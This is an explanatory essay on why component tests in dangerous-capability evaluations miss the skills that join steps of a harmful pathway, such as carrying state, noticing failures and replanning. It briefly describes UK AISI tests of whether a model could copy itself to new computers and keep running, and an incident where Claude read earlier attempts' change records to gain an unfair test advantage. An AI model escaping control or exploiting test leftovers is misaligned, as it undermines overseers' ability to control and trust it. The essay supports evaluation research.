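# The skills that join the steps of a harmful pathway, and why component tests miss them

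## Steps, the work between them, and tests of single steps

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could bring about serious harm, either by helping a person or by acting on its own. Nobody can safely stage most such harms as experiments, so AI developers and government institutes usually work from a pathway, which is the ordered set of steps an actor would take from a starting point to a specified harm. For each step that matters, they write a component test, in which the tester prepares the inputs, states the goal and examines that step alone. In a real project, someone also has to decide what comes next, carry results forward, notice that an earlier step went wrong and change the plan. These integration skills belong to no single step, so a component test gives an AI system little occasion to use them.

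An ordinary office project has the same structure without the harm. Suppose a company wants to move its customer records from an old database to a new one, in six steps:

1. List every table in the old system and who uses it.
2. Decide which old field becomes which new field.
3. Merge duplicates and repair broken entries.
4. Export the cleaned records in a format that the new system accepts.
5. Load them into the new system.
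6. Compare the two systems, move the staff across and shut the old one down.

### From a threat model to a set of tests

A threat model describes who might do harm with an AI system, and how. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) explains how to turn a threat model into a test. The tester first names the decision that the result will inform, such as whether to release a model. The tester then narrows the threat model to a risk scenario with a particular kind of actor, target and period. From this scenario, the tester identifies the critical capabilities, those that would make the most difference to that actor, and sets a threshold for each, above which it counts as dangerous.

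Their worked example concerns software developers with no security training who attack the power plant or waterworks that employs them. General programming and researching the target from outside are removed from the list of capabilities, because these people can already program and work inside the target. The remaining capability is getting from one machine to others within the network, and the threshold is that code from the AI system does this and causes damage in 10% of attempts.

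*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 recorded instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks. It drew up seven typical attack chains, identified which stages of each chain take attackers the most time, effort and knowledge, and matched 50 test challenges to those bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model long since superseded, solved 11 of them. The single stage is a natural unit for this approach because a defender who learns that AI makes one stage much easier knows where to spend money.

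*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the aim of evaluation in terms of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and the ladder is whatever the actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, materials and access. An evaluation should measure how many missing rungs the AI system supplies. CSIS also wants testers to record which human interventions remain, and that record can include the joining of steps. If a person still has to carry each result to the next step, the system has not supplied that rung.

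In the records project, the actor might be an office manager with no database training, and the outcome might be a working new system. The manager can list the tables and move the staff to the new system without help. Steps two to five are the bottlenecks, so the tester writes four tasks. The task for step four might consist of a folder of clean records, a finished table of field decisions and a script that checks the format of the export. The tester could add a fifth task that runs the whole project, and Gekker and colleagues recommend a mix of narrow and end-to-end tests in most cases. But a list of steps does not prompt anyone to write that task, because joining the steps is not on the list.

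### Four skills that join the steps

Sequencing means working out which steps must come before others. Cleaning has to come before the export, or the duplicates will be exported too, and the shutdown has to wait for the comparison. Some of the order is flexible, so repairs to postal addresses can begin before the field decisions are settled. Good sequencing also includes finding missing steps. The list of six omits a freeze on new entries in the old system, which belongs between steps three and four. Without it, any customers the sales staff enter there after the export will be missing from the new system.

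The second skill is carrying forward state, which is everything a later step needs from earlier ones. Suppose step three merges customer 1047 into customer 2210. At step five, whoever loads the invoices needs the list of merges to attach customer 1047's invoices to 2210. A handoff is the point at which one step's result becomes the next step's input. Besides files, the handoffs in this project have to include a failed attempt (loading 50,000 records at once made the system time out) and an open question (the accounts department has yet to explain what status code H means).

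The third skill is noticing that a step failed. This is easy when the software reports an error, but a silent failure gives no signal at the time. Suppose the export writes dates with the day first, while the new system reads the month first and tries the other order only when that gives an impossible date. The 25th of March is imported correctly, but the 4th of March becomes the 3rd of April. No error message appears, and the number of records is correct. The first sign may come at step six, when an invoice has a later date than its own payment. Correcting only that invoice would leave thousands of others wrong, so the skill includes tracing the fault back to the export.

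Replanning means changing the remaining steps because of what an earlier step produced or failed to produce. Here the company has to empty the new system, repeat the export with unambiguous dates and load the data again. If the licence for the old system ends on Friday and a full reload would take until Monday, a better plan is to save a complete copy of the old data, load the active customers first and leave the rest for the following week. Replanning also depends on the other skills. For example, the company can't reload just the faulty batches unless it has a record of which ones they were.

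### What an AI agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that pursues a goal using tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, and that needs much less human oversight than a chatbot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition the ability to adapt during tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, which comes close to a list of the integration skills.

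Mechanically, an agent is a model in a loop. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a set of 40 security challenges for AI agents, write each turn *t* of the loop as three operations:

- Act: (*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = Act(*m*ₜ). The model reads its memory *m* and writes a response *r*, which contains an action *a*, such as a command to open a file.
- Execute: (*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ) = Execute(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ). The software runs the action on the environment *s*, here a computer, which changes the environment and returns an observation *o*, such as the contents of the file.
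- Update: *m*ₜ₊₁ = Update(*m*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *o*ₜ). The software adds the response and the observation to the memory for the next turn.

The model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, limits the memory. The agent in *Cybench* had a much tighter limit, because its memory held only the original instructions and the last three responses and observations. If such an agent settled a field decision at turn five of the records project, it would have the decision in view at turns six, seven and eight, but would lose it at turn nine unless it had copied the decision into a later response or saved it to a file.

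The scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, helps determine what to keep. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes several common arrangements. The scaffold can replace a long working text with a summary, delete old tool results, or let the model write notes to files. It can also keep a complete log outside the context window, from which the agent fetches earlier passages on request. A context reset occurs when the scaffold clears or summarises the working text and the agent resumes from what was saved. Anthropic warns that discarding text irreversibly can cause failures, because it is hard to know in advance what later turns will need. For example, the summary "cleaning finished, 312 duplicates merged" is accurate but useless at step five if the agent needs to know which duplicates were merged.

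A test score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another benchmark for agents. After Anthropic corrected faults in the tasks and grading and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from the scaffold, but they are a good reason to check the scaffold, tasks and grading before concluding much from a low score.

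### What the tester prepares

Capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs, are the most familiar component tests in computer security. They come from competitions in which teams search a program or a server for a hidden piece of text, the flag, and submit it for points. *Capture the Flags* (2026) gives a simple case in which the participant receives an encrypted message and the code that encrypted it, and has to recover the original.

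In *Cybench* the agent receives a description of the goal, a set of starter files, and in many tasks the address of a server to work on. An automatic evaluator gives the submitted answer a 1 if it matches the correct flag and a 0 if it doesn't. The agent therefore knows from the start what to look for and where, and a correct flag confirms that the task is finished. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that CTF platforms typically present one target, identified in advance, with no active defences, whereas a real attacker has to find the vulnerable machine first.

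Zhang and colleagues also divided each challenge into subtasks, so that an agent could earn partial credit. With these subtasks, the tester can end up joining some of the steps for the agent. In one run that they print, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the last, which asked for the flag. It wrongly answered the second, which asked which file contained a certain flaw, but the third question then named that file. We can't tell from this run whether GPT-4o would have recovered from its mistake without that help. For this reason, *Cybench* reports guided and unguided scores separately. Gekker and colleagues advise using the unguided score when the concern is a model acting alone, and the subtask score when the concern is a model helping a human attacker with particular tasks.

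Preparing this much makes the result easy for a computer to grade, gives every model the same problem, and helps link a failure to a particular weakness. Anthropic recommends starting each attempt from a clean environment because leftovers distort the score. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of changes from earlier attempts. A clean start is sound practice for repeated attempts at one task, but when a tester turns six steps of a project into six separate tasks, it also removes whatever the agent would have had to carry from one step to the next. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that each CTF typically demonstrates a single skill in isolation, while real attacks can chain several discoveries together. They still regard carefully chosen CTFs as effective proxies for real hacking.

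### Why evaluators began to doubt these tests

That defence was easier to accept while the tests were hard. In 2024 the best agents in *Cybench*, working without subtasks, solved only challenges that had taken human teams 11 minutes or less. *CT0* (2026) reports that, over two years of new models, the best systems went from solving under 20% of a 33-challenge subset to solving above 80%, with three attempts allowed at each challenge. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) cites a February 2026 evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute found that the most capable models solved nearly all medium to hard challenges.

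The complaint had reached the news by July 2026, when Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that earlier benchmarks had focused on isolated tasks and no longer captured how AI systems behave in realistic environments. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that testers were still very far from measuring whether a model could "in a real environment, do something dangerous". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it benefits from this claim, but the rise in published scores can be confirmed without relying on the company.

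Tests of single steps can have two separate faults. The first is saturation, when nearly every model passes and the test no longer distinguishes strong models from the strongest. The second is isolation, when steps are tested apart from one another, and harder puzzles do not fix it. *CT0* responded to saturation by scoring models on 171 guided subtasks, with one attempt at each and a small budget. The strongest reference model solved 56.1%, so the test again separated models, but it had become more of a component test than before. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) addresses isolation, arguing that existing benchmarks do not sufficiently evaluate whether an agent can connect a break-in through a website to the work that follows inside the network. CyScenarioBench, which consists of full scenarios, is part of the same effort.

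Luca Righetti made a more general case in an earlier essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, with biology as his example. When a model passes a knowledge test, critics reply that knowing facts is not the same as making a laboratory procedure work, so experts write a test of troubleshooting. If the model passes that, critics reply that a novice would not know what to ask, and the next test has to measure how well the model mentors beginners in a real laboratory. Righetti calls this pattern a "one-directionality", because a model that fails is probably safe, while a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Passing is especially inconclusive for component tests, because a model can score high on every step whether it joins the steps well or badly. Failing is also weaker evidence of safety than this pattern suggests. Righetti notes that in the troubleshooting test the human experts could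 use tools and the models could not, so the models' low scores may have understated what they could do.

Righetti's remedy is to work backwards from a test that would settle the matter. He imagines a randomised trial in which non-experts try to produce a relatively harmless virus, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each participant would have $50,000, perhaps three months and a secure laboratory, and would have to find the procedure, buy the equipment and learn the manual skills alone. The trial would measure end-to-end success, which means reaching the final goal in one attempt without the tester fixing anything along the way. It would be slow and expensive, and Righetti accepts that it might prove impractical or unethical. He also suggests that a trusted team could carry out the most dangerous steps for the participants. That would make the trial safer, but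 at each of those steps the organisers would again be preparing the input for the next one.

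## Why isolated tasks cannot show how well steps are joined

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used component tests to study whether a model could copy itself to new computers and keep running on its own. It worked backwards from that outcome to four capabilities the model would need, then divided these into 20 evaluations and 86 tasks. Anyone who divides a pathway this way must make each task solvable for an agent that has seen none of the others. The tester therefore supplies whatever the missing steps would have produced, and never learns whether the agent could have produced it.

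### What the tester supplies

A component test starts with a stated goal, so the agent has no sequencing to do. In the records project, an agent told to "export the cleaned records" learns from the instruction that cleaning comes before the export and is already finished. The missing freeze on new entries also goes unnoticed, because no sales staff are adding customers to a test database. The tester has also decided how much effort the step deserves, since each task has its own limit on time or turns. An agent with only one task can't fail in either of the ways reported in *ChainWorld* (2026), which joins ordinary desktop tasks into chains. Some agents there kept working on the first task and barely began the others, while some started several tasks and finished none.

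When a task is tested in isolation, prepared inputs replace the information that would have been carried over from earlier steps. *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) contains chains of chores for a simulated hospital robot and labels what each chore takes from earlier ones, such as the position of a trolley or a choice the robot made. In one chain, which involves counting surgical instruments, a card in the first picture names the forceps that the robot should leave alone. The robot sees the card once and needs the information in the next subtask. A tester who split this chain into separate tasks would have to show the card again, so the test would no longer check whether the robot had kept the information.

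A handoff can also go wrong when every step succeeds by its own standard. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), a simulated humanoid robot had to walk through a door and then go to an object. Based on its success rates on each task alone, it should have completed both 89% of the time, but it did so only 71% of the time. The robot came out of the door at varying angles, and sometimes the object was no longer in view. A test of the second task that always starts with the object in view would miss this problem.

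Testing single steps with prepared inputs assumes that the agent does no better from the states it reaches by itself than from the states the tester prepared. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls this the transport assumption and points out that tests of single steps never check it. The assumption holds for the robot, which did worse from the position it had reached by itself. But an agent that has cleaned 50,000 records may know their peculiarities well, and could export them more reliably than an agent that first sees them in a prepared folder.

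Testers usually supply some signal of success or failure as well. *APIFlow-Bench*, by Wan, Nourian and colleagues at the software company Postman (2026), tests agents on linked requests to online services. Each task opens with a request that has already failed and an error message with a truthful hint. This is a reasonable design, because hidden requirements would reward reckless guessing, but it means that even a test of error recovery begins after someone has noticed the error. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that agents struggled most when they had no measure of success and had to judge their own work. The agents sometimes plotted their intermediate results to inspect them, but they mostly misread the plots or failed to act on them. They could monitor their own performance when the researchers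 added explicit measures and thresholds to the prompts, but in a real project nobody provides such thresholds for every step.

Finally, giving each task a clean start removes the agent's earlier mistakes. The security company Irregular reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models that do well on individual tasks commonly fail when they have to resolve errors they caused themselves. In one example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test built on business web applications, an agent recognised that it had made an error and tried to correct it, then moved on to the next subtask without checking whether the correction had worked. An isolated test of that next subtask would have started with correct data, so the unchecked correction would have made no difference.

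### A flaw in step two that appears at step five

Delayed failure makes these omissions more serious. Suppose the agent in the records project reaches step two before the accounts department has explained status code H. It guesses that H means "on hold" and marks customers with that code as suspended in the new system. In fact, H means "head office", and head offices pay the invoices for their branches. While cleaning the data at step three, the agent deletes suspended customers with no orders in the past two years. This removes most of the head offices, because the branches place the orders. The export at step four has the correct format, but at step five the new system rejects thousands of invoices because the records of the customers who should pay them are missing.

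The error messages point to the invoices, which are correct. The agent has to look back through three steps that seemed to succeed before it finds the cause. It then has to correct the field decision, recover the deleted records from the old system and repeat everything after step two. A note at step two that the meaning of H was a guess would make most of that search unnecessary.

A component test of step two catches the wrong guess if the answer key includes the meaning of H, but then the tester, rather than the agent, has found the error. If the key checks only that every old field has a place in the new system, the agent passes. The test of step five can't expose the error in either case, because the tester has prepared a complete list of customers for it. The agent never has to deal with an error caused by its own earlier work.

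### Two agents with the same component scores

A small model shows how much can depend on the joints. Let *p* be the probability that an agent succeeds at a step in isolation, which is what a component test estimates. Let *h* be the probability that the handoff is sound, *d* the probability that the agent notices a failed step, and *r* the probability that it then repairs the failure. A stage succeeds if the handoff is sound and one of two things happens: the step works the first time, with probability *p*, or it fails and the agent notices and repairs it, with probability (1 − *p*)*dr*. The success rate per stage is therefore

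*q* = *h*[*p* + (1 − *p*)*dr*]

and the end-to-end success rate over six stages is *q*⁶. For simplicity, the formula includes a handoff at every stage, so the first one is the handoff from the user to the agent. A tester who multiplies the component scores calculates *p*⁶ instead, as if every handoff were sound and the agent never repaired anything.

The table compares that calculation with two invented agents, A and B.

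| Case | *p* | *h* | *d* | *r* | *q* | Success over six stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component scores multiplied | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 53% |
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.962 | 79% |
| Agent B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.819 | 30% |
| Agent B with perfect steps | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.900 | 53% |

Agents A and B both score 90% on every component test. A tester who sees only those scores can't tell which agent produced them, or therefore whether 53% is too high or too low. The figure is correct only if the losses at handoffs exactly cancel the gains from repair, which happens when *h* = *p*/[*p* + (1 − *p*)*dr*]. Agent A would need sound handoffs about 93% of the time to meet this condition, and agent B would need them about 99% of the time because it repairs so little.

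The last row of the table shows that agent B could pass every component test every time and still finish barely half of its projects. Gains in component scores can also be a poor guide to gains in end-to-end success. If agent B's *p* rose from 0.90 to 0.95, its end-to-end success would rise from 30% to 40%. If its handoffs instead became as reliable as agent A's, its success would rise to 53% with no change in any component score.

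The model assumes that the stages are independent, so success at one doesn't change the odds at the next. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show why this matters with a case in which one hidden condition determines the result of every attempt. In the records project, the condition might be whether the agent can read the old database format. If there is a 90% chance that it can, and nothing else goes wrong, the agent completes all six steps 90% of the time, but multiplying the six scores of 90% gives 53%.

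The model also keeps all four values constant, although they can differ between steps and change during a run. Five steps at 100% and one at 40% average 90%, but their product is 40%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that an average pass rate doesn't show how the probability of success varies across tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew. The formula also gives the agent only one chance to notice a failure, at the stage where it occurs, so it can't represent the misread code H.

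### What happens when researchers join the steps

Comparisons with real runs show errors in both directions. The humanoid robot fell 18 points short of the product of its separate scores. Wan and colleagues found the reverse when they tested 19 models on single subtasks and on chains of 20. The models passed 93% of the individual subtasks and 74% of the long chains, while the product of the subtask scores predicted about 41%. (The 74% leaves out chains that no model passed. With those included, the figure is 61%.)

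Good repair may explain part of this surplus, but the design of the chains also matters. The agent received one overall goal, and the grader checked the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. Successful runs typically needed only 14 calls for 20 nominal subtasks. Some of the 20 were therefore unnecessary, and multiplying in their scores counted risks that the agent never had to take.

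In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested this effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. They used ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, ran every task 100 times from start to finish, and graded the complete runs in two ways. When success required every intermediate answer to be correct and in order, the product of the milestone scores was a good estimate of the success rate for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the product was clearly too low for seven. In a scavenger hunt with five puzzles, it predicted 39%, but the agent reached the right answer 79% of the time. The researchers attribute this gap to a fixed list of milestones covering only some of the routes to the goal.

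The good agreement under strict grading does not show that scores from typical component tests can be multiplied. The researchers started each milestone from one of the agent's own successful runs up to that point, with its full text so far. The agent therefore had to work with the state it had produced, which a typical component test would have replaced with prepared inputs.

Irregular writes that task-only tests conceal integration failures and therefore "underestimate operational risk". Concealed failures would normally make a tester overestimate the risk, because the agent would look more capable than it is. A tester underestimates the risk when the agent can repair its mistakes or take a route that the list of steps omits. Both errors are possible for the same agent, and the component scores don't show which is larger.

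A gap between subtask and whole-task scores also doesn't by itself show that an agent joins steps badly. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests administrative work in healthcare, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of subtasks but only 51.9% of whole tasks. Six independent subtasks at 89.7% each would give 52% even if the agent had no trouble joining them, so the size of the gap means little without the number of subtasks. Agents in *SaaS-Bench* passed between 23% and 44% of checkpoints and completed under 4% of tasks, which the paper describes as a mathematical consequence of having 10 to 20 checkpoints per task. To measure how well an agent joins steps, a tester needs its success rates on the same steps run alone, and neither pair of figures includes them.

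### When every component test fails

An agent that fails every component test seems like an easier case. Phuong and colleagues (2024) ran two early Gemini models on a task with four milestones, starting each model ten times from a prepared state at every milestone. Each model failed all 40 of its unguided attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at single milestones an agent with such a record could make before the record no longer guaranteed, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task was at most 1%.

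The answer depends on how much progress a failure erases. The guarantee holds for 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed. With a small success probability *p* at each of *k* milestones and a budget of *B* attempts, the chance of finishing is roughly *Bp*ᵏ in the first case and (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*! in the second, so extra attempts help far more when the agent keeps its progress.

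Carrying state includes keeping progress, and the 40 failures give no information about how well the agent does this. Even the smaller guarantee depends on the transport assumption and on the absence of any other route to the goal.

### Do long component tasks already test the joints?

An evaluator could reply that component tasks are no longer small. Cleaning 50,000 records takes many separate actions, and the agent has to choose their order, keep track of results and correct mistakes. This is a fair objection to the model above, because *p* already accounts for any mistakes the agent notices and repairs within a step. If joining steps within a long task resembles joining separate tasks, a high score on long component tasks is good evidence of integration skills.

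An agent may perform differently within a task than between tasks. Within a task, it usually pursues a single stated goal, and all of its work may fit in one context window. Between tasks, it may have to switch to a different kind of work, resume after a context reset, and decide for itself whether the previous step is good enough.

Horstmann and colleagues provide some evidence from a seven-stage pipeline that begins with videos of fruit flies and ends with a statistical test of whether manipulating certain neurons with light changes how long the flies' legs stay on the ground. Experts need anything from hours to months to build a stage, so each stage itself involves joining many steps. Agents reliably passed several stages when given each one alone. The researchers then gave agents the instructions for all seven stages at once and asked for the complete analysis. Pass rates fell for locating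 points on the flies' bodies, placing their paths on a common map and, to a lesser degree, recognising when they were walking.

Errors passed on from earlier stages can't explain these three declines, because the researchers graded each stage independently of what came before. The researchers suggest that the agents had trouble managing long instructions and sustaining attention. In the formula, *p* itself was lower inside the project than in isolation, and improving *h* would not have corrected that. The study is small, with three trials for each agent and task, and can't support much of a conclusion about the complete pipeline. No agent passed the stage that tracks the flies' bodies even in isolation, so failure at the end was likely however well the agents joined the steps.

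A better test of the objection would divide one project at several scales. The same agent would attempt the six steps separately, then in pairs, then in two halves, and finally as a whole, with the same tools and total budget. Some runs would start from prepared inputs and others from the agent's own earlier work. If results on the halves predicted the result on the whole with either kind of input, long component tasks would be an adequate substitute for the whole project. If they predicted it only when the agent continued from its own work, testers could still divide the project into steps but would have to stop preparing the inputs. If the agent did worse on the whole than even those results predicted, joining long tasks would differ from joining the steps within them.

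### Is joining steps a general skill?

It is also possible that integration is one general skill, which any sufficiently long task would measure. An agent that keeps good notes and checks its results in an office project might do the same in a network attack, in which case evaluators could measure the skill without building a dangerous scenario. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, offers some support for this idea. It finds that in several kinds of task, agents that can do the parts do not reliably complete the whole, and it suggests a shared cause: most agents have little ability to detect an early error and undo it.

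Developers already rely on a broader version of this idea. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) how its members compare a new model with an earlier one they judged safe. They prefer benchmarks that correlate strongly with general capability, so that they can draw conclusions about dangerous domains without testing each one exhaustively. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts of how well a model performs as an agent. These forecasts reduce the model's results on many benchmarks to one number, the component that accounts for most of the variation, and predict its performance from that number. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that such extrapolation becomes less reliable as a model approaches a threshold of concern, which is when the decision matters most.

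Some integration skills look more general than others. Keeping a list of completed steps is much the same work in every field, but noticing a silent failure often requires knowledge of the subject. An accountant may see at once that an invoice can't be dated later than its payment, but have no idea whether a laboratory culture looks healthy. An agent could therefore have a high *d* in one domain and a low one in another.

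To test whether skill at joining steps is general, researchers would have to measure the difference between each model's end-to-end result and the result that its separate steps predict. Correlating overall scores would not be enough, because a stronger model is likely to have a higher *p* in every domain. The measurements would have to cover many models in several unrelated domains, with the same scaffold and grading method throughout. If the models that gained most from joining steps in one domain also gained most in the others, integration would be largely general, and a harmless long task could stand in for a dangerous one. If the ranking changed from domain to domain, evaluators would need a joined test for each kind of pathway. Wan and colleagues have collected such data for 19 models, but only in one domain.

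## Carrying a running total over many turns

Adding up a list of numbers is harmless and easy to grade, and each step uses the result of the one before. Sinha and colleagues used such sums to study how well language models carry state, in an experiment released in September 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026. Models that made almost no mistakes on single steps lost the correct total within a few turns, and most of them made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

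### A task with the plan supplied

The experiment depends on a distinction between planning and execution. Planning means deciding which information to look up or which tools to use, and in what order. Execution means carrying out those decisions. In the records project, the six steps are a plan, and an agent could follow them in order and still lose the list of merged customers.

Sinha and colleagues were responding to a dispute about why models fail on long but simple puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues had argued in 2025 that such failures expose an "illusion of thinking". But the models followed the right procedure for many steps before going wrong, so they seemed to know the plan. To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues had to give the models both the plan and the knowledge.

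Each model received a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99, which stayed in the conversation throughout. The total started at zero. At every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their values, added them to the total and replied with the new total. In one example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the first answer is 57. The next words, "doubt" and "cable", are worth −64 and −32, which brings the total to −39. In the main experiments, the models had to answer at once, without writing out any working.

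Looking up one word and adding its value is one step, and a turn can contain several. The researchers measured three kinds of accuracy:

- Step accuracy is the share of steps in which the model updates the total correctly, even if the total it started from was wrong.
- Turn accuracy applies the same rule to a whole turn.
- Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake at all up to a given point.

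Suppose the model answers 58 instead of 57, and then −38 instead of −39. The second turn is correct under turn accuracy, because the model correctly subtracted 96 from its previous answer, but the run fails under task accuracy. Carrying an old mistake forward does not lower turn accuracy, so a fall in turn accuracy means that the model is making new mistakes.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

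Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It completes *H* steps without error with probability *p*ᴴ. To find the length at which its success rate falls to some level *s*, set *p*ᴴ = *s* and take logarithms of both sides. This gives *H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and therefore

*H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*)

Sinha and colleagues call *H* the horizon length. The table gives its value to the nearest step for two success rates.

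| Step accuracy *p* | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is about −(1 − *p*), so the horizon at 50% is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth, as when accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon about ten times longer. On a benchmark of short questions, the same rise looks like the end of progress, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

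The same formula works for the six-stage model of agents A and B, with the success rate per stage, *q*, in place of *p*. Agent A has an even chance of finishing a project of about 18 stages, while agent B has the same chance with a project of between three and four.

### Accurate steps and wrong totals

The researchers first tested two families of open-weight models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving the models one word per turn. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right every time. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, even though the task needs no extra knowledge. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its error rate were constant, *p* would be about 0.955 (0.955¹⁵ is roughly 0.5), or about one error in every 22 turns.

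Component tests would have missed this. When the researchers tested looking up a word and adding two numbers separately, with no total to maintain, the models were nearly perfect on both. When they gave the model each number directly, so that it only had to add the number to its previous total, accuracy slowly declined, though less than in the full task. The difficulty therefore lies mainly in maintaining the total, and it grows when the model also has to look something up. A smaller share of the errors concerned format. For example, Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote out a calculation where the instructions allowed only the answer, which counted as a failure.

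### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. One possible cause is the growing length of the conversation. Another is that earlier mistakes in the conversation make the model more likely to make new ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

To separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of earlier mistakes, they replaced the model's earlier answers with their own. They kept the format the same, varied the share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history is entirely correct, any decline since the first turn has to come from the length of the conversation. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes caused the extra decline, because the length has not changed.

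Both effects appeared. With a correct history, larger models lost less accuracy by turn 100, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were almost perfect. But planted errors lowered the accuracy of these models too, so greater size did not solve self-conditioning. The researchers suggest that self-conditioning occurs because language models are trained largely to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after a long series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

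A component test with a clean start can't show this effect. In the six-stage model, *p* would be lower after a failure, but the tester measures it only before one.

The evidence for self-conditioning outside arithmetic is weaker. For three agent benchmarks, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and looked for agents that kept repeating their own errors. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. But an agent can repeat a bad plan for other reasons, and nobody altered the histories of these runs to check.

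### Removing the mistakes from view

The researchers tried hiding past errors with a sliding window that kept only the most recent turns in the context, and the models lasted longer as the window became smaller. This works for a running sum because the next total depends only on the last total and the new words. In a project whose later steps need older results, a sliding window would cause the same losses as the short memory of the agent in *Cybench*. *LEAD* (2026) compared shortening the context with isolating the reasoning steps from one another, and found that isolation was the main source of reliable execution.

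Asking the models to check their previous total before continuing had mixed results. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. Some Qwen3 models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

A cleaned history can also mislead an agent when the mistake has had effects outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that researchers had demonstrated self-conditioning only with planted histories, where nothing exists outside the text. They saved 319 situations in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, had just entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over.

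When the researchers added a truthful note about the error and the correct value, the new model got 66% of the next entries right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content. In another version, they rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong value in the grid. The success rate was then 44%, compared with 50% with the history unchanged. Someone who tidies up the history in the records project should therefore keep the error visible until the new database is also correct.

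### Reasoning models and long single turns

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out their thinking before they answer, resisted self-conditioning. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not make Gemma3 resistant. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They also suggest that each turn may have been a fresh start because the software deleted the thinking from earlier turns.

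They also noticed that the written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The models may have ignored their last total and recomputed the sum from the words, which were all still in the conversation. That is a sensible strategy for this task, but it avoids carrying state. An agent at step five of the records project can't rebuild the list of merges without doing step three again. The result is good evidence that past mistakes need not distort the next calculation, but weaker evidence that reasoning models carry state well.

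The researchers then measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed with as few as two. R1, the reasoning model built on it, reached 200. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These 2025 results are for models that their developers have since replaced.

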